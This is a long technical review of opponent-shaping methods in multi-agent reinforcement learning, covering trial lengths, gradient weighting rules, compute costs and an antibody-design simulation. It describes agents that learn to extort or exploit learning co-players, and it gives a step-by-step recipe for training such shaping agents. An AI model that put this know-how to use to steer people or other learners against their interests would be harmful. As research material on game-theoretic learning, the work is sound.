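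### The Good Shepherd

Balaguer and colleagues were interested in institutions, such as a tax system, that affect what people learn to do. They call the trained agent a mechanism and its co-players participants. The participant starts each trial with random parameters. It then plays against the mechanism and takes a gradient step on its own return, 50 times, while the mechanism's policy stays fixed. The mechanism then takes one gradient step on the sum of its 50 returns. Only 49 of the participant's updates count, because the last one comes too late to affect any of those returns.

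For the prisoner's dilemma, the mechanism's entire policy is five probabilities that specify how to respond to the last round. These probabilities don't depend on the episode number or on whether the participant has started learning to cooperate. The mechanism can still shape the participant's learning, because a fixed policy determines which changes in the participant's behavior bring more reward. If cooperation reliably brings a better response than defection, the participant's gradient leads it toward cooperation.

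Balaguer and colleagues tested this on 12 two-player games. In 11 of them, the trained mechanism matched the best of several fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat. In the prisoner's dilemma, it did significantly better than every fixed strategy. They got similar results whether they computed the mechanism's gradient by differentiating through the participant's learning or estimated it by trying many slightly altered mechanisms.

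They also trained a mechanism to divide a common fund among four participants, who each decided how much to contribute. Its reward was the participants' average welfare, so it was designed to shape their behavior in their own interests. It produced more welfare than the standard rules for dividing the fund, both in simulation and with groups of four people playing ten rounds. The human data came from 236 groups, but they had to discard 39% of the responses because the program had filled in random moves for people who dropped out.

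### What memory adds

Khan and colleagues compared these methods by training an agent with each one against naive learners, then testing it against new naive learners. The scores are averages per round, with the agent's score listed first.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| **Shaper** | −0.1, −2.8 | 0.9, −0.9 |
| **M-FOS** | −0.6, −2.3 | 0.8, −0.8 |
| **Good Shepherd** | −1.0, −1.3 | 0.0, 0.0 |
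| **Two naive learners** | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, summing reward over the co-player's learning was enough to escape mutual defection. The Good Shepherd agent and its co-player mostly cooperated, with a small advantage for the agent. Shaper's scores imply that it defected against a cooperating co-player in about 90% of rounds, a much more one-sided result.

The co-player's score of −2.8 is remarkably low, because a player that always defects averages at least −2 whatever Shaper does. A learner that had found its best reply to a fixed policy would have scored at least −2, so Shaper must have kept its co-player from finding such a reply during the trial. The Good Shepherd plays the same policy in every episode, and a co-player that learns well will eventually find the best reply to it. An agent with memory can instead change its play as the co-player changes.

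The same limit is clearer in matching pennies. A learning opponent will learn to exploit a fixed policy that favors heads, and the opponent can always guarantee itself an average of zero by playing at random. The Good Shepherd can therefore average zero at best. An agent that remembers earlier episodes can track changes in the opponent's play and anticipate the next ones, which is how Shaper won nearly every round.

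The results were similar in the gridworld versions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners earned 5.6 each per episode, the Good Shepherd earned 16.2 and Shaper earned 22.4. Shaper's co-players earned 21.5, so in this game the extra reward did not come at their expense. In matching pennies, Shaper averaged 0.14 and the Good Shepherd zero.

Summing reward across episodes therefore gives an agent an incentive to shape its co-player, and memory gives it more ways to do so. The Good Shepherd's results in the prisoner's dilemma support the first claim, as does the comparison between the two versions of LILI, which holds memory equal. The gap between the Good Shepherd and Shaper supports the second, although Shaper also has a larger network.

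The matching pennies scores need more caution, because memory can raise an agent's score in that game without any shaping. An agent that only tracked the opponent's current habits and played the best reply would also win, even if it was not rewarded for influencing them. To separate the effect of memory from that of shaping, researchers would need to train an agent with Shaper's memory on single-episode rewards, the combination used in LILI (No Influence). Khan and colleagues did not include such an agent in their comparison.

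### Taking context away

Khan and colleagues tested Shaper in matching pennies with its hidden state reset between episodes, but they still summed rewards over the whole trial.

| | Length 2 | Length 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Shaper** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Shaper with its hidden state wiped** | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The paper's account of this experiment is inconsistent in two ways. The description of the method and the captions of the training curves say that wiping the hidden state removes context, but the results table labels the altered agent as lacking history. The meaning of "length" also changes. In the description of the method and the captions, it means the length of an episode, but in the discussion of the results it first means the number of episodes in a trial, which is 2, and then the length of an episode, which is 100.

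The most plausible reading is that the altered agent lacked context and that episodes lasted 2 or 100 rounds. Wiping memory between episodes doesn't change what the agent sees within an episode, so only context can be missing. This reading also explains the scores, because 100 rounds give an agent enough time to work out from scratch how the co-player currently plays and then take advantage of it, while two rounds do not. If the lengths were numbers of episodes, a longer trial would give the altered agent no more time within each episode, and its recovery would be hard to explain.

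On that reading, wiping memory between episodes is a weak safeguard, because it removed the agent's advantage only when episodes were too short for it to relearn what was wiped. The exact figures deserve less weight than the pattern, since the table gives no measure of variation between runs and the unaltered Shaper's 0.5 is well below the 0.9 it earned in the main comparison.

### End-of-episode flags

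The two-by-two table treats the sum of rewards as something the designer chooses. In practice, the code often takes the boundary from a flag that the game returns with each step. Call it d, with a value of 1 on the last step of an episode and 0 otherwise. A typical program works backward through its records and computes the return that follows each step as

Gₜ = rₜ + γ(1 − dₜ)Gₜ₊₁

When d is 1, the calculation leaves out everything after that step. In a 10-episode trial, the first-episode concession from the earlier example is worth +2.6 if the program ignores the flags and γ is 1, but −1 if it uses them. The rest of the run can be identical, so a program could play ten episodes against a learning co-player, keep the agent's memory throughout, report the trial's total reward on its charts, and still train the agent to maximize each episode's reward separately.

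Meulemans and colleagues deliberately ignore the flags in COALA-PG, their method for training agents to shape naive learners. But the naive co-players train on single episodes, and the program adds no estimate of later reward at the end of each one.

The same flag can also restart the game and wipe the agent's memory. At the end of an episode, Shaper needs to restart the game but keep the agent's memory and let the return continue. A program that uses one flag to control all three cannot do this.

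UCL DARK's *Pax*, the open-source library that contains Shaper's code, has separate settings for the number of steps in an episode and the number of episodes in a trial, and a separate function for resetting memory. The interval between updates can also differ from the length of an episode. In the library's introductory example, an episode lasts 50 steps, but the program updates the agent after every 10. It passes the agent's memory from one batch of steps to the next and never calls the reset function inside the loop.

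### Value estimates that reach past the boundary

Bootstrapping, which Pardo and colleagues used to train their hopping robot, can move the boundary too. A second network estimates the reward still to come, and the program uses the estimate in place of the rest of the sum:

Gₜ ≈ rₜ + γ(1 − dₜ)V(next observation and memory)

If the program ignores the flags, the estimate at the end of episode 1 includes the expected reward from episode 2, the estimate at the end of episode 2 includes the expected reward from episode 3, and so on. Over many updates, reward from distant episodes comes to affect the estimate for the first. A program can therefore update the agent after every episode, which looks like E = 1, and still train it on something close to an endless sum of rewards.

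A value estimate for the next episode can reward shaping only if it depends on how the agent affected the co-player. If the program wipes the agent's memory when the game restarts, the value network receives the same input at the start of every episode, so its estimate is the same whether the co-player has become more or less cooperative. Adding the same number to every return does not favor any action. If the agent keeps its memory, the estimate can be higher after episodes in which the co-player started to cooperate, and the agent gets credit for that. Wiping memory therefore blocks credit from value estimates, but not from actual rewards summed across episodes. The agent in The Good Shepherd learned to shape with no memory of earlier episodes.

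Algorithms often combine actual rewards with value estimates, using a parameter, also written λ, to set the balance. Meulemans and colleagues set it to 1 in their experiments, so an action's credit came from the rewards that followed it in the trial. However, their pseudocode starts the backward sum from the last value estimate instead of zero. Unless the implementer ensures that this estimate is zero, the agent gets credit for predicted reward from after the trial's end.

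### New co-players or the same ones

Shaper, the Good Shepherd and COALA-PG all start each trial with a fresh co-player and discard what the last one learned, which makes each trial self-contained. If the program kept the co-player, its last update in one trial would affect reward in the next. The first trial's reward sum would still not include that effect, but a nonzero value estimate at the end of the trial could include it.

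Ordinary simultaneous training of two naive learners is the extreme case, in which each trial lasts one episode and the program never replaces the co-player. Each learner's influence on the other lasts indefinitely, but neither gets credit for it. Keeping the co-player therefore doesn't by itself create an incentive to shape it. The influence still accumulates outside the objective, though, and any other process that compares results over many trials could respond to it.

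A program can also replace co-players partway through a sum. Parekh and Losey add up reward over all of a robot's encounters, while its partners may change without warning. From the point of view of incentives, a random replacement works much like a random end to the trial. If there is a 50% chance after each episode that the co-player will be replaced, the concession from before is worth

−1 + 0.4(0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + …) = −0.6

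even if the sum never ends.

Starting every trial with a beginner causes a different problem, because late in training a skilled agent faces an unskilled co-player. Khan and colleagues found that in CoinGame the agent could take all the coins before the beginner reached them. The beginner then had nothing to learn from, and the agent scored highly by preventing it from learning. They recommend first checking that a beginner can learn the game against a fully trained naive learner. In CoinGame, a beginner could do so only after they centered each player's view of the board on that player.

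Meulemans and colleagues faced a similar difficulty in a game about cleaning a river and harvesting apples, where a beginner would have needed too many episodes to become competent. In some of their experiments, they started each naive co-player as a copy of one of the agents in training. This gives the agent a capable learner to shape from the first episode, but changes in the agent's policy also change the starting co-players in later trials. Each trial's gradient is computed with the starting co-player taken as given, so the agent gets no credit for this influence. Even so, a rise in its score over training may partly reflect a change in its opponents.

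## Estimating the gradient over a long trial, and what it costs

When the co-player learns from many games at once and the gradient estimate does not account for this, a training program can train the agent much as if trials lasted two episodes, even if it sums reward over 20 episodes, keeps the agent's memory throughout and handles every end-of-episode flag correctly.

### One action among B games

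A single game gives a noisy estimate of how well a policy works, so a naive learner usually plays B games in parallel and updates once, using the average of their gradients. If the agent concedes in only one of those games, it moves the average by about 1/B as much as it would by conceding in all of them. But the updated learner then plays all B games of the next episode, so the small change affects every one of them.

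In the earlier example, a concession loses 1 point and gains 0.4 points in every later episode. If B is 16, conceding in one game loses 1 point in that game and gains 0.4/16 = 0.025 points per later episode in each of the 16 games. The net value across all the games is still −1 + 0.4(E − 1), which is positive when E is at least 4.

A policy gradient method has to estimate this balance from sampled play. It makes each action more or less likely according to the reward credited to it, so the result depends on which rewards the method credits and how it weights them. Meulemans and colleagues compare three rules for assigning this credit. In the table, "now" means reward from the rest of the current episode in the action's own game, and "later" means reward from the remaining episodes of the trial.

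| Rule | Credit for one action | Error |
|---|---|---|
| **COALA-PG** | (now) / B + (later, summed over all B games) / B | None |
| **Batch-unaware** | (now) / B + (later, own game only) / B | Later reward counts about B times too little |
| **M-FOS** | (now) + (later, summed over all B games) / B | Current reward counts B times too much |

The objective is the agent's total reward per game, averaged over the B games. Its exact gradient credits each action with the average, over all B games, of the reward that follows it. The action cannot affect the other games until the co-player updates, so COALA-PG leaves out the other games' rewards for the current episode, which removes noise without changing the expected gradient. The batch-unaware rule treats each game as a separate trial and omits the action's effect on the other B − 1 games. The M-FOS rule includes those games but does not divide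 the current episode's reward by B. Both errors give reward from later episodes about 1/B of its proper weight relative to reward from the current one.

For the concession with B = 16, the credits are as follows.

| Rule | Credit for a first-episode concession | At E = 20 | Positive from |
|---|---|---|---|
| **COALA-PG** | −0.0625 + 0.025(E − 1) | +0.41 | E = 4 |
| **Batch-unaware** | −0.0625 + 0.0016(E − 1) | −0.03 | E = 42 |
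| **M-FOS** | −1 + 0.025(E − 1) | −0.53 | E = 42 |

More generally, under either faulty rule, a first-episode concession in a trial of E episodes gets the same credit as it would in a correctly weighted trial of 1 + (E − 1)/B episodes. For E = 20 and B = 16, that is 2.2 episodes. Doubling B, a common way to reduce noise, lowers it to 1.6. The incentive to shape never reaches zero, however, because a concession that gives up little enough reward still gets positive credit.

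Meulemans and colleagues also measured how much of the gradient came from current reward and how much from later reward during training. The two parts stayed in balance with COALA-PG, but under the other two rules the later part was tiny by comparison. Their equations and the rest of the paper show that M-FOS gives too little weight to future episodes, although one sentence in their discussion of the prisoner's dilemma seems to say it gives too much.

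In the code, the rules differ by two switches, so someone reviewing a training run can check for the problem by looking at the settings. One switch averages later reward over the games, and the other divides current reward by B. COALA-PG turns both on, M-FOS turns on only the averaging, and the batch-unaware rule turns both off. The right setting depends on the co-player. If the co-player does not update during the trial, the parallel games never affect each other, and the batch-unaware rule is correct. A program that mixes learning and fixed co-players therefore has to switch between COALA-PG and the batch-unaware rule.

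### Results against naive learners

In the prisoner's dilemma runs described earlier, agents trained with COALA-PG exploited naive learners late in the trial. Those runs used E = 20 and B = 16. That trial length falls between the example's two thresholds, 4 and 42. Meulemans and colleagues trained each agent for 3,000 updates. They tuned the settings separately for each rule, then ran five new seeds. Tuning produced the same settings each time, so the comparison isolates the effect of the weighting.

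Agents trained with COALA-PG extorted the naive learners, while agents trained with the other two rules defected from the start. The calculation predicts this pattern, although its thresholds come from an invented concession and would differ for the concessions these agents could actually make.

Extortion here means a policy that makes cooperation the co-player's best reply but gives the agent most of the benefit. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability 5/7 if the co-player cooperated in the last round, and defects otherwise. On Meulemans and colleagues' scale, where mutual defection scores 0 and mutual cooperation scores 1, a co-player that always cooperates then averages 3/7 and the agent averages 9/7. The co-player does better than it would by defecting, but the agent gains three times as much.

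Meulemans and colleagues also trained agents on a version of the game simple enough to compute exact gradients. Those agents learned extortion too, even when they started out always defecting. Summing reward over the co-player's learning therefore favors extortion in this game, which helps to show that the M-FOS rule's gradient estimate from sampled play caused the defection, not the objective.

This criticism applies only to part of the original M-FOS work. Lu and colleagues used exact returns in their matrix games, so the problem of sampling from parallel games does not arise there, and their agent averaged −0.51 against a naive learner's −2.14. Their paper does not explain how the sampled version handles parallel games, so Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed the rule from the published code and also replaced the original two networks with a single recurrent one.

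Lu and colleagues used the sampled version in the Coin Game, a game of colored coins, with trials of 16 episodes and a batch size of 512. Khan and colleagues later tested Shaper in the same game. If the co-player learned from the whole batch, the M-FOS rule gave a concession in the first episode the same value it would have in a trial of about 1.03 episodes. The agent still beat its co-player by 44.26 to −24.62. A large win over a beginner is weak evidence of shaping in this game, but the co-player did learn to pick up more coins of its own color, which is what successful shaping would produce.

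Meulemans and colleagues found the same ranking of the rules in CleanUp-lite, their game about cleaning a river and harvesting apples. Dirt in the river slows the growth of apples, so each player would like the other to do the cleaning. Players can also freeze each other for five steps with a "zap". With E = 100 and B = 32, agents trained with COALA-PG earned more than agents trained with the other rules. Their naive co-players zapped less and cleaned more than the agents did. They still earned more than co-players facing agents trained with the other rules, because the river was cleaner and apples were more plentiful.

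Getting the gradient right for naive learners does not prepare an agent for other opponents. Lee and colleagues built their own version of COALA-PG, trained it only against naive learners and entered it in a prisoner's dilemma tournament, where it came last of nine methods. Only one of its eight opponents was a naive learner, so the result is weak evidence of how well it shapes naive learners.

### Steps, time and noise

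If each update of the agent uses N trials, each with its own co-player and B parallel games, one update takes N × B × E × T steps of play. In the prisoner's dilemma runs, this was 128 × 16 × 20 × 10, or about 410,000 steps. In CleanUp-lite, with 100 episodes of 64 steps, it was about 105 million.

For a second CleanUp-lite experiment, Meulemans and colleagues cut the trial to 5 episodes, doubled B to 64 and trained for 30,000 updates instead of 3,000. In both experiments, each trained agent used about 315 billion steps. The shorter trials were practical partly because the naive co-players started as copies of the trained agents. The experiments also used different mixes of opponents, so comparing them does not show which trial length is better.

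The episodes in a trial have to run in order, because each one needs the co-player that the previous update produced. Extra processors therefore let more trials run at once without making any of them finish sooner. An agent that remembers the whole trial also has to learn from a sequence of E × T steps. Meulemans and colleagues chose a recurrent network called Hawk because its running time and memory use grow only in proportion to the length of that sequence.

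Longer trials also change how noisy the gradient estimate is. COALA-PG credits each action with reward from every later episode, including reward the action did not cause. If each episode adds independent noise, the total noise grows with the square root of the number of later episodes. A lasting benefit grows in proportion to that number, so it becomes easier to detect as trials lengthen. But if 80% of the concession's benefit survives each further update, the total benefit never exceeds 2 points while the noise keeps growing, so the benefit eventually becomes harder to detect. An action's effect within its own episode doesn't grow with trial length either, so past some point extra episodes also make ordinary play harder to learn.

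### Differentiating through the co-player's updates

Methods in the LOLA family avoid some of this noise by calculating how each co-player update depends on the agent's parameters. Over a long trial, the calculation multiplies the effects of many updates. If each update enlarges a small change by 10%, the change roughly doubles over 7 updates but grows almost 14,000-fold over 100. If each update instead shrinks the change by 10%, almost nothing remains after 100.

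Meta-MAPG, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2020, differentiates through the agent's own updates as well as the co-player's. Lu and colleagues reported that it reached only 7 updates in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with the 100 they used for M-FOS, and left it out of their comparison. They instead tested their own variant, M-MAML, which differentiates in the same way but uses exact returns. M-MAML ran for 100 updates, so the limit of 7 probably comes more from noisy estimates than from differentiation itself. But M-MAML averaged only −1.25 against a naive learner, well below M-FOS's −0.51. M-MAML learns a starting policy and then follows ordinary gradient steps, whereas M-FOS can set any policy for the next episode.

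Lee and colleagues faced the same difficulty in 2026. Their method, DUOS, learns a rule for updating an agent's policy after each match, and its training lifetimes last 100 matches. They add random noise to each policy update and reinforce the noisy updates that lead to higher reward later in the lifetime, so they don't have to differentiate through the learning across all 100 matches. To reduce the variance in this comparison, they run four lifetimes from the same starting policies and judge each against the average of the other three.

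### Evolutionary search

Evolution strategies do not assign credit to individual actions. The training program makes many slightly altered copies of the agent, plays a full trial with each, and moves the agent's parameters toward the copies that scored best. Each copy plays all B games the same way, so its score includes its full effect on the co-player's update, and the 1/B problem does not arise. The program also does not need to backpropagate through thousands of steps.

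Khan and colleagues trained Shaper this way and concluded that only evolutionary methods worked in their long games. Their most direct evidence comes from training M-FOS both ways. The scores are the agent's average reward per episode against naive learners.

| | Coin Game | Prisoner's dilemma gridworld | Matching pennies gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| **M-FOS, evolution strategies** | 3.13 | 15.49 | 0.11 |
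| **M-FOS, policy gradient** | 0.94 | 7.42 | 0.04 |
| **Two naive learners** | 0.47 | 5.56 | −0.10 |

The conclusion is too strong as a general rule. In the 100-episode matrix games of Lu and colleagues, a policy gradient method beat a genetic algorithm, another form of evolutionary search, against naive learners. It averaged −0.51 in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with −0.745 for the genetic algorithm, and 0.20 in matching pennies, compared with 0.13. The genetic algorithm did better against LOLA, averaging −0.73 compared with −1.03 for the policy gradient method.

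Both findings make sense given how many decisions a trial contains. In these matrix games, M-FOS chose one policy per episode, so a trial had 100 decisions. Shaper chooses every move, and its prisoner's dilemma trials had 100 episodes of 100 rounds, or 10,000 decisions. But policy gradients can still work in long trials, since COALA-PG learned to shape in CleanUp-lite over 6,400 steps. The poor results for M-FOS with policy gradients may partly reflect the faulty weighting, if Khan and colleagues kept the original rule. No one has settled the question by comparing COALA-PG with evolution strategies on the same long game with the same budget.

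Evolutionary search also takes a lot of computation. In the prisoner's dilemma, Khan and colleagues ran 5,000 updates, each using 1,000 altered copies. Each trial lasted 10,000 steps, so one update took at least 10 million steps, not counting parallel games. Training an agent on the prisoner's dilemma gridworld, with trials of 64,000 steps, took about five days on eight graphics processors.

### How the amount of data grows

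*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (Fung, Wan and colleagues, 2024) derives a limit on how much experience an agent needs to learn to shape a naive learner. It simplifies M-FOS by replacing the networks with tables and allowing only policies on a grid. To encourage exploration, the simplified algorithm assigns the highest possible reward to anything the agent has tried too few times. Even in the worst case, the agent's expected reward is, with high probability, within a chosen error ε of the best available on the grid in all but a limited number of episodes.

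That number depends on the outer discount β through the factor

1 / (ε³(1 − β)⁶)

Since β corresponds to an effective trial length of 1/(1 − β) episodes, the limit grows with the sixth power of that length. Doubling the length multiplies the limit by 64, and raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by a million.

Trial length itself enters only if the agent has to work from past play. If the agent can see both players' current policies, the size of its table depends on the game and the grid but not on how long the trial is. If it sees the record of play instead, the table needs an entry for every possible record, and the limit includes the factor

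(S × A)^(2nh)

where S is the number of states in the game, A the number of actions, n the number of players and h the number of steps in the trial. In one-round matching pennies, S × A is 2 and n is 2, so every additional step multiplies the limit by 16.

Fung and colleagues checked this factor by giving an agent a record of the last 2, 3 or 4 actions, and found that learning time grew roughly as predicted. They used three seeds and had to simplify the agent further, because the version that sees both policies did not fit in computer memory even for this tiny game. Because the experiment varied how much the agent remembered, not the number of episodes over which it summed reward, it supports keeping memory short more directly than keeping trials short.

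These limits are far too high to use for planning a training run. For the prisoner's dilemma trials that COALA-PG used, S × A is 10 and h is 200, so the factor is 10 to the power of 800, but Meulemans and colleagues needed about 120 million episodes. Unlike a table, which treats every record of play separately, a network can apply what it learns from one record to similar ones.

### Choosing a trial length

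The trial lengths in published work range from 5 to 600 episodes.

| Work | Game | Episodes per trial | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| **M-FOS** (Lu and colleagues) | Matrix games | 100 | Exact returns |
| **M-FOS** (Lu and colleagues) | Coin Game | 16 | 16 |
| **Shaper** (Khan and colleagues) | Prisoner's dilemma | 100 | 100 |
| **Shaper** (Khan and colleagues) | Coin Game | 600 | 16 |
| **Shaper** (Khan and colleagues) | Gridworld matrix games | 500 | 128 |
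| **COALA-PG** (Meulemans and colleagues) | Prisoner's dilemma | 20 | 10 |
| **COALA-PG** (Meulemans and colleagues) | CleanUp-lite, naive co-players only | 100 | 64 |
| **COALA-PG** (Meulemans and colleagues) | CleanUp-lite, mixed co-players | 5 | 64 |
| **Language-model agents** (Garcia Segura and colleagues) | Matrix games | 5 | 20 |
| **DUOS** (Lee and colleagues) | Matrix games | 100 | Exact returns |

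The paper's list of settings for the 600-episode Shaper trials carries the label "matching pennies", but the 16-step episodes match its Coin Game settings.

Some of these trials are effectively shorter than they look. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS using policy gradients with an outer discount of 0.99, which makes a 100-episode trial equivalent to about 63 undiscounted episodes. Lee and colleagues average the results over the first 10, 25, 50 and 100 updates instead of choosing a single length. This puts about 44% of the weight on the starting policy and the ten that follow it, and only 12% on the last 50. By the same measure, their 100-match lifetimes are equivalent to about 25 matches, although each lifetime still requires playing all 100.

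The co-player's learning speed matters at least as much as the number of episodes, so copying an episode count from the table is risky. A designer who wants the agent to shape its co-player can choose a meta-episode length as follows.

1. **Measure the effect of a concession.** Make two copies of a partly trained co-player. Concede in all B games of one episode against the first copy and in none against the second, then let both keep learning. Compare the agent's reward in each later episode. Conceding in every game matters here, because noise would probably hide the effect of a single one. Repeat this at several stages of the co-player's learning and with several kinds of concession.

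2. **Find the shortest trial that pays.** Add up the measured gains until they exceed the cost. In the running example, this gives 4 episodes if the benefit lasts and 5 if 80% of it survives each further update.

3. **Allow for the end of the trial.** Late concessions do not pay, so the shortest trial rewards conceding only at its start. In the example, a 12-episode trial rewards it in nine episodes.

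4. **Check the weighting.** If the co-player learns from parallel games, use COALA-PG's weights or evolution strategies. Under either faulty rule with B = 16, the trial would need 42 episodes before even a first-episode concession paid.

5. **Work out how many updates the budget allows.** The prisoner's dilemma runs used about 1.2 billion steps. With the same N, B and T, that budget allows 60,000/E updates.

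| Trial length, E | Agent updates | Episodes in which the example concession pays |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15,000 | 1 of 4 |
| 12 | 5,000 | 9 of 12 |
| 20 | 3,000 | 17 of 20 |
| 100 | 600 | 97 of 100 |

6. **Compare a few lengths at equal cost.** Train agents at the shortest promising length, at twice that length and at four times, giving each the same number of steps instead of the same number of updates. Then test them all on one trial longer than any used in training. Testing is cheap compared with training, and it can reveal an agent whose advantage disappears once the co-player has had more time to learn. Khan and colleagues ran such a test on Shaper in the prisoner's dilemma gridworld. Its average reward was 22.4 per episode in the main evaluation and 21.9 when they let the co-player learn for 1,000 episodes, twice the length of a training trial. If doubling the trial length brings no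 clear improvement across several seeds, keep the shorter trial and spend the remaining steps on more updates.

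## How behavior changes as trials lengthen

Lengthening a trial gives an agent more reason to give up reward now for influence later, but results don't always improve with length. In simulations of antibodies and an evolving dengue virus, each increase in length improved the long-run result when every design got the same number of optimization steps. With a fixed computing budget, an intermediate length did best. When two agents both try to shape each other, looking further ahead can turn cooperation into mutual defection.

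Only a few experiments vary the horizon alone, meaning the number of co-player adaptations whose consequences count toward the agent's objective. The M-FOS, Shaper and COALA-PG papers do not vary trial length against a fixed set of opponents. The cleanest evidence comes from the virus simulations, LOLA's look-ahead and the discount in Meta-Value Learning.

### Antibodies against an evolving virus

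In ADIOS, Towers and colleagues treat an antibody as the agent and a virus as its co-player. The antibody's payoff is

(its binding to the virus) − (its binding to a human protein) − (the virus's binding to its target on human cells)

and the virus's payoff is the negative of this. The second term penalizes antibodies that stick to everything. The third penalizes the virus for escaping in a way that leaves it unable to infect cells.

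At each step of viral escape, the simulator makes 15 copies of the current virus and mutates them at random, changing one amino acid per copy on average. It then picks one copy as the next virus, favoring those with higher payoffs. The antibody stays the same throughout. Like the agent in The Good Shepherd, the antibody can influence its co-player only by affecting which changes raise the co-player's payoff.

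The design process starts from a random antibody and runs for 30 optimization steps. At each step, the program compares the current antibody with 39 variants, each differing by one amino acid, and keeps the best. To score a candidate, it simulates five runs of H escape steps and averages the antibody's payoff over the original virus and its H successors. Towers and colleagues did this for a dengue protein with H set to 0, 5, 10, 20 and 100, then tested all the finished antibodies over 100 escape steps.

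After any given number of optimization steps, antibodies designed with a longer horizon scored better on the 100-step test. None of the myopic antibodies (H = 0) beat any of the top 10% of those designed with H = 100. The long-horizon antibodies gave up some performance against the original virus, so the myopic ones held the virus back better at first. The two types were about level after 10 escape steps, or roughly 10 mutations, and the H = 100 antibodies did better from then on.

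Part of this result follows from the definitions. The test is the H = 100 objective, so a perfect search with H = 100 could not do worse than a search with any other horizon. Likewise, a perfect search with H = 0 would give the best payoff against the original virus. But performance need not improve steadily between those horizons. Suppose a mutation in the antibody helps for the first five escape steps and does greater harm after the tenth. A designer using H = 5 would accept it, one using H = 0 might not, and the H = 0 antibody would then do better over 100 steps. The steady improvement from H = 0 to 5, 10 and 20 is therefore an experimental finding about dengue in this simulator, and another game might not show it.

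### A shorter horizon for a fixed budget

The number of binding calculations grows in proportion to H, so an optimization step with H = 100 takes about five times as much compute as one with H = 20. When Towers and colleagues compared horizons at equal total compute, H = 20 did far better than H = 100. Even with equal numbers of steps, H = 20 nearly matched H = 100. A designer without enough compute to optimize the true objective fully may therefore get a better result by optimizing over a shorter horizon.

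The team repeated the experiment with West Nile virus, influenza, MERS-CoV and the bacterium *Clostridium difficile*. Antibodies designed with long horizons beat myopic ones on the 100-step test in all four cases, but the order among the longer horizons varied. On West Nile virus and MERS-CoV, H = 100 trailed H = 20 after 30 optimization steps, even without adjusting for compute. The test uses the same objective that the H = 100 designs were optimized for, so the search was probably incomplete. Towers and colleagues say the H = 100 designs had not converged and expect them to win with more optimization, but they did not run the longer searches. On *C. difficile*, H = 100 was clearly the best on every measure.

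### Steering the virus or withstanding it

An antibody could perform well across 100 steps without influencing the virus, simply by binding to many variants. To separate this robustness from shaping, Towers and colleagues let the virus evolve for 100 steps against antibodies from each horizon, then tested every antibody against every resulting virus, including those that had evolved against a different antibody.

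Viruses that had evolved against H = 100 antibodies were easier targets for antibodies from every horizon. Antibodies from the other horizons played no part in that evolution, so the H = 100 antibodies must have pushed the virus toward variants that are easier to bind in general.

However, antibodies designed with H = 5 and H = 10 bound to these weakened viruses slightly better than the H = 100 antibodies did. The longest horizon had the strongest influence on the virus but made the antibodies somewhat less robust. Towers and colleagues suggest combining both kinds of antibody in one treatment.

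They also tested whether the influence survives when the virus adapts to something else at the same time, by adding a second, myopic antibody that accounted for half of the virus's payoff. The shaping effect weakened but was still clearly visible. A co-player that learns from several partners would probably also be harder to shape, because each partner controls only part of what it learns from.

All these results come from simulation. Towers and colleagues describe their binding model as a toy and do not expect it to produce effective medicines. They designed the dengue antibodies with a fast, simplified version of the model and checked them with a more detailed one, so the results do not depend on flaws specific to the fast version. But both versions assume that the viral protein keeps its shape, which is doubtful because over 100 escape steps the virus could accumulate dozens of mutations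 in a protein of only 97 amino acids. The comparison of horizons depends less on this assumption, since it needs only an opponent that adapts.

### Looking further ahead with LOLA

As described earlier, a LOLA agent differentiates through a simulated update of its co-player. With a look-ahead of M steps, it simulates M naive updates in a row and improves

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δ₁θ₂ + Δ₂θ₂ + … + Δ_Mθ₂)

where Δ₁θ₂ is the first simulated update, Δ₂θ₂ the second, and so on. This counts only the return after the last simulated update, whereas a trial of M + 1 episodes also counts the returns along the way. The simulated learner starts from the real co-player's current parameters each time.

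Meulemans and colleagues trained pairs of LOLA agents against each other in the prisoner's dilemma, with look-aheads of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 20 steps and 64 random seeds. They computed returns exactly, which eliminated sampling noise. Agents with few look-ahead steps learned to cooperate, while those with many ended up with low rewards.

Meulemans and colleagues tested whether low rewards meant that the agents had learned to always defect. They froze a policy trained with 20 look-ahead steps and trained a new naive learner against it. The learner came to cooperate on unfair terms, so the frozen policy was extortionate. Always defecting could not have had this effect, because it gives a co-player no reason to cooperate.

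Two extortionate policies do badly together because each returns less cooperation than it receives. The earlier example cooperates with probability 5/7 if the other player has just cooperated and otherwise defects. When two such players meet, each one's chance of cooperating falls to 5/7 of its previous value every round. If both start by cooperating, that chance is about 19% after five rounds and 3% after ten.

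Meulemans and colleagues explain the sweep by arguing that cooperation between shaping agents requires two incentives. The first, to shape learners, moves an agent from constant defection toward extortion. The second comes from playing against an extortionate agent that does not give in, which makes it worthwhile to cooperate more. With a short look-ahead, LOLA has both incentives because the simulated learner still resembles the real co-player. After 20 simulated updates, the learner has given in to the agent's demands and no longer resembles the co-player, so only the incentive to extort remains.

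To restore the missing pressure, they mixed LOLA's gradient with the ordinary gradient against the co-player's current policy, giving the ordinary gradient more weight as the look-ahead grew. This improved the results of agents with long look-aheads.

| Look-ahead steps | Weight on LOLA's gradient | Weight on the ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
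| 10 | 60% | 40% |
| 20 | 40% | 60% |

The simulated learner's step size was 5 in every setting of the sweep except the one-step look-ahead, where it was 10. One step of size 10 covers about as much learning as two steps of size 5, so comparing look-aheads of 1 and 2 gives only weak evidence about the effect of length. The step size was constant for look-aheads from 2 to 20, and the decline at long look-aheads does not depend on the one-step setting.

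Both agents' look-aheads also changed together, so the decline does not show that a longer look-ahead is bad for an agent whose co-player is naive. *COLA* describes the problem as an inconsistency, since LOLA treats its co-player as a naive learner even when the co-player also uses LOLA. A longer look-ahead extends this mistaken forecast. Long trials against real co-players don't have this fault, because the co-player's actual learning determines what happens in later episodes.

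### Looking further ahead with Meta-Value Learning

In the two-number game of Cooijmans and colleagues, players using Meta-Value Learning reached the outcome they both prefer from more starting points when a higher discount factor made them look further ahead.

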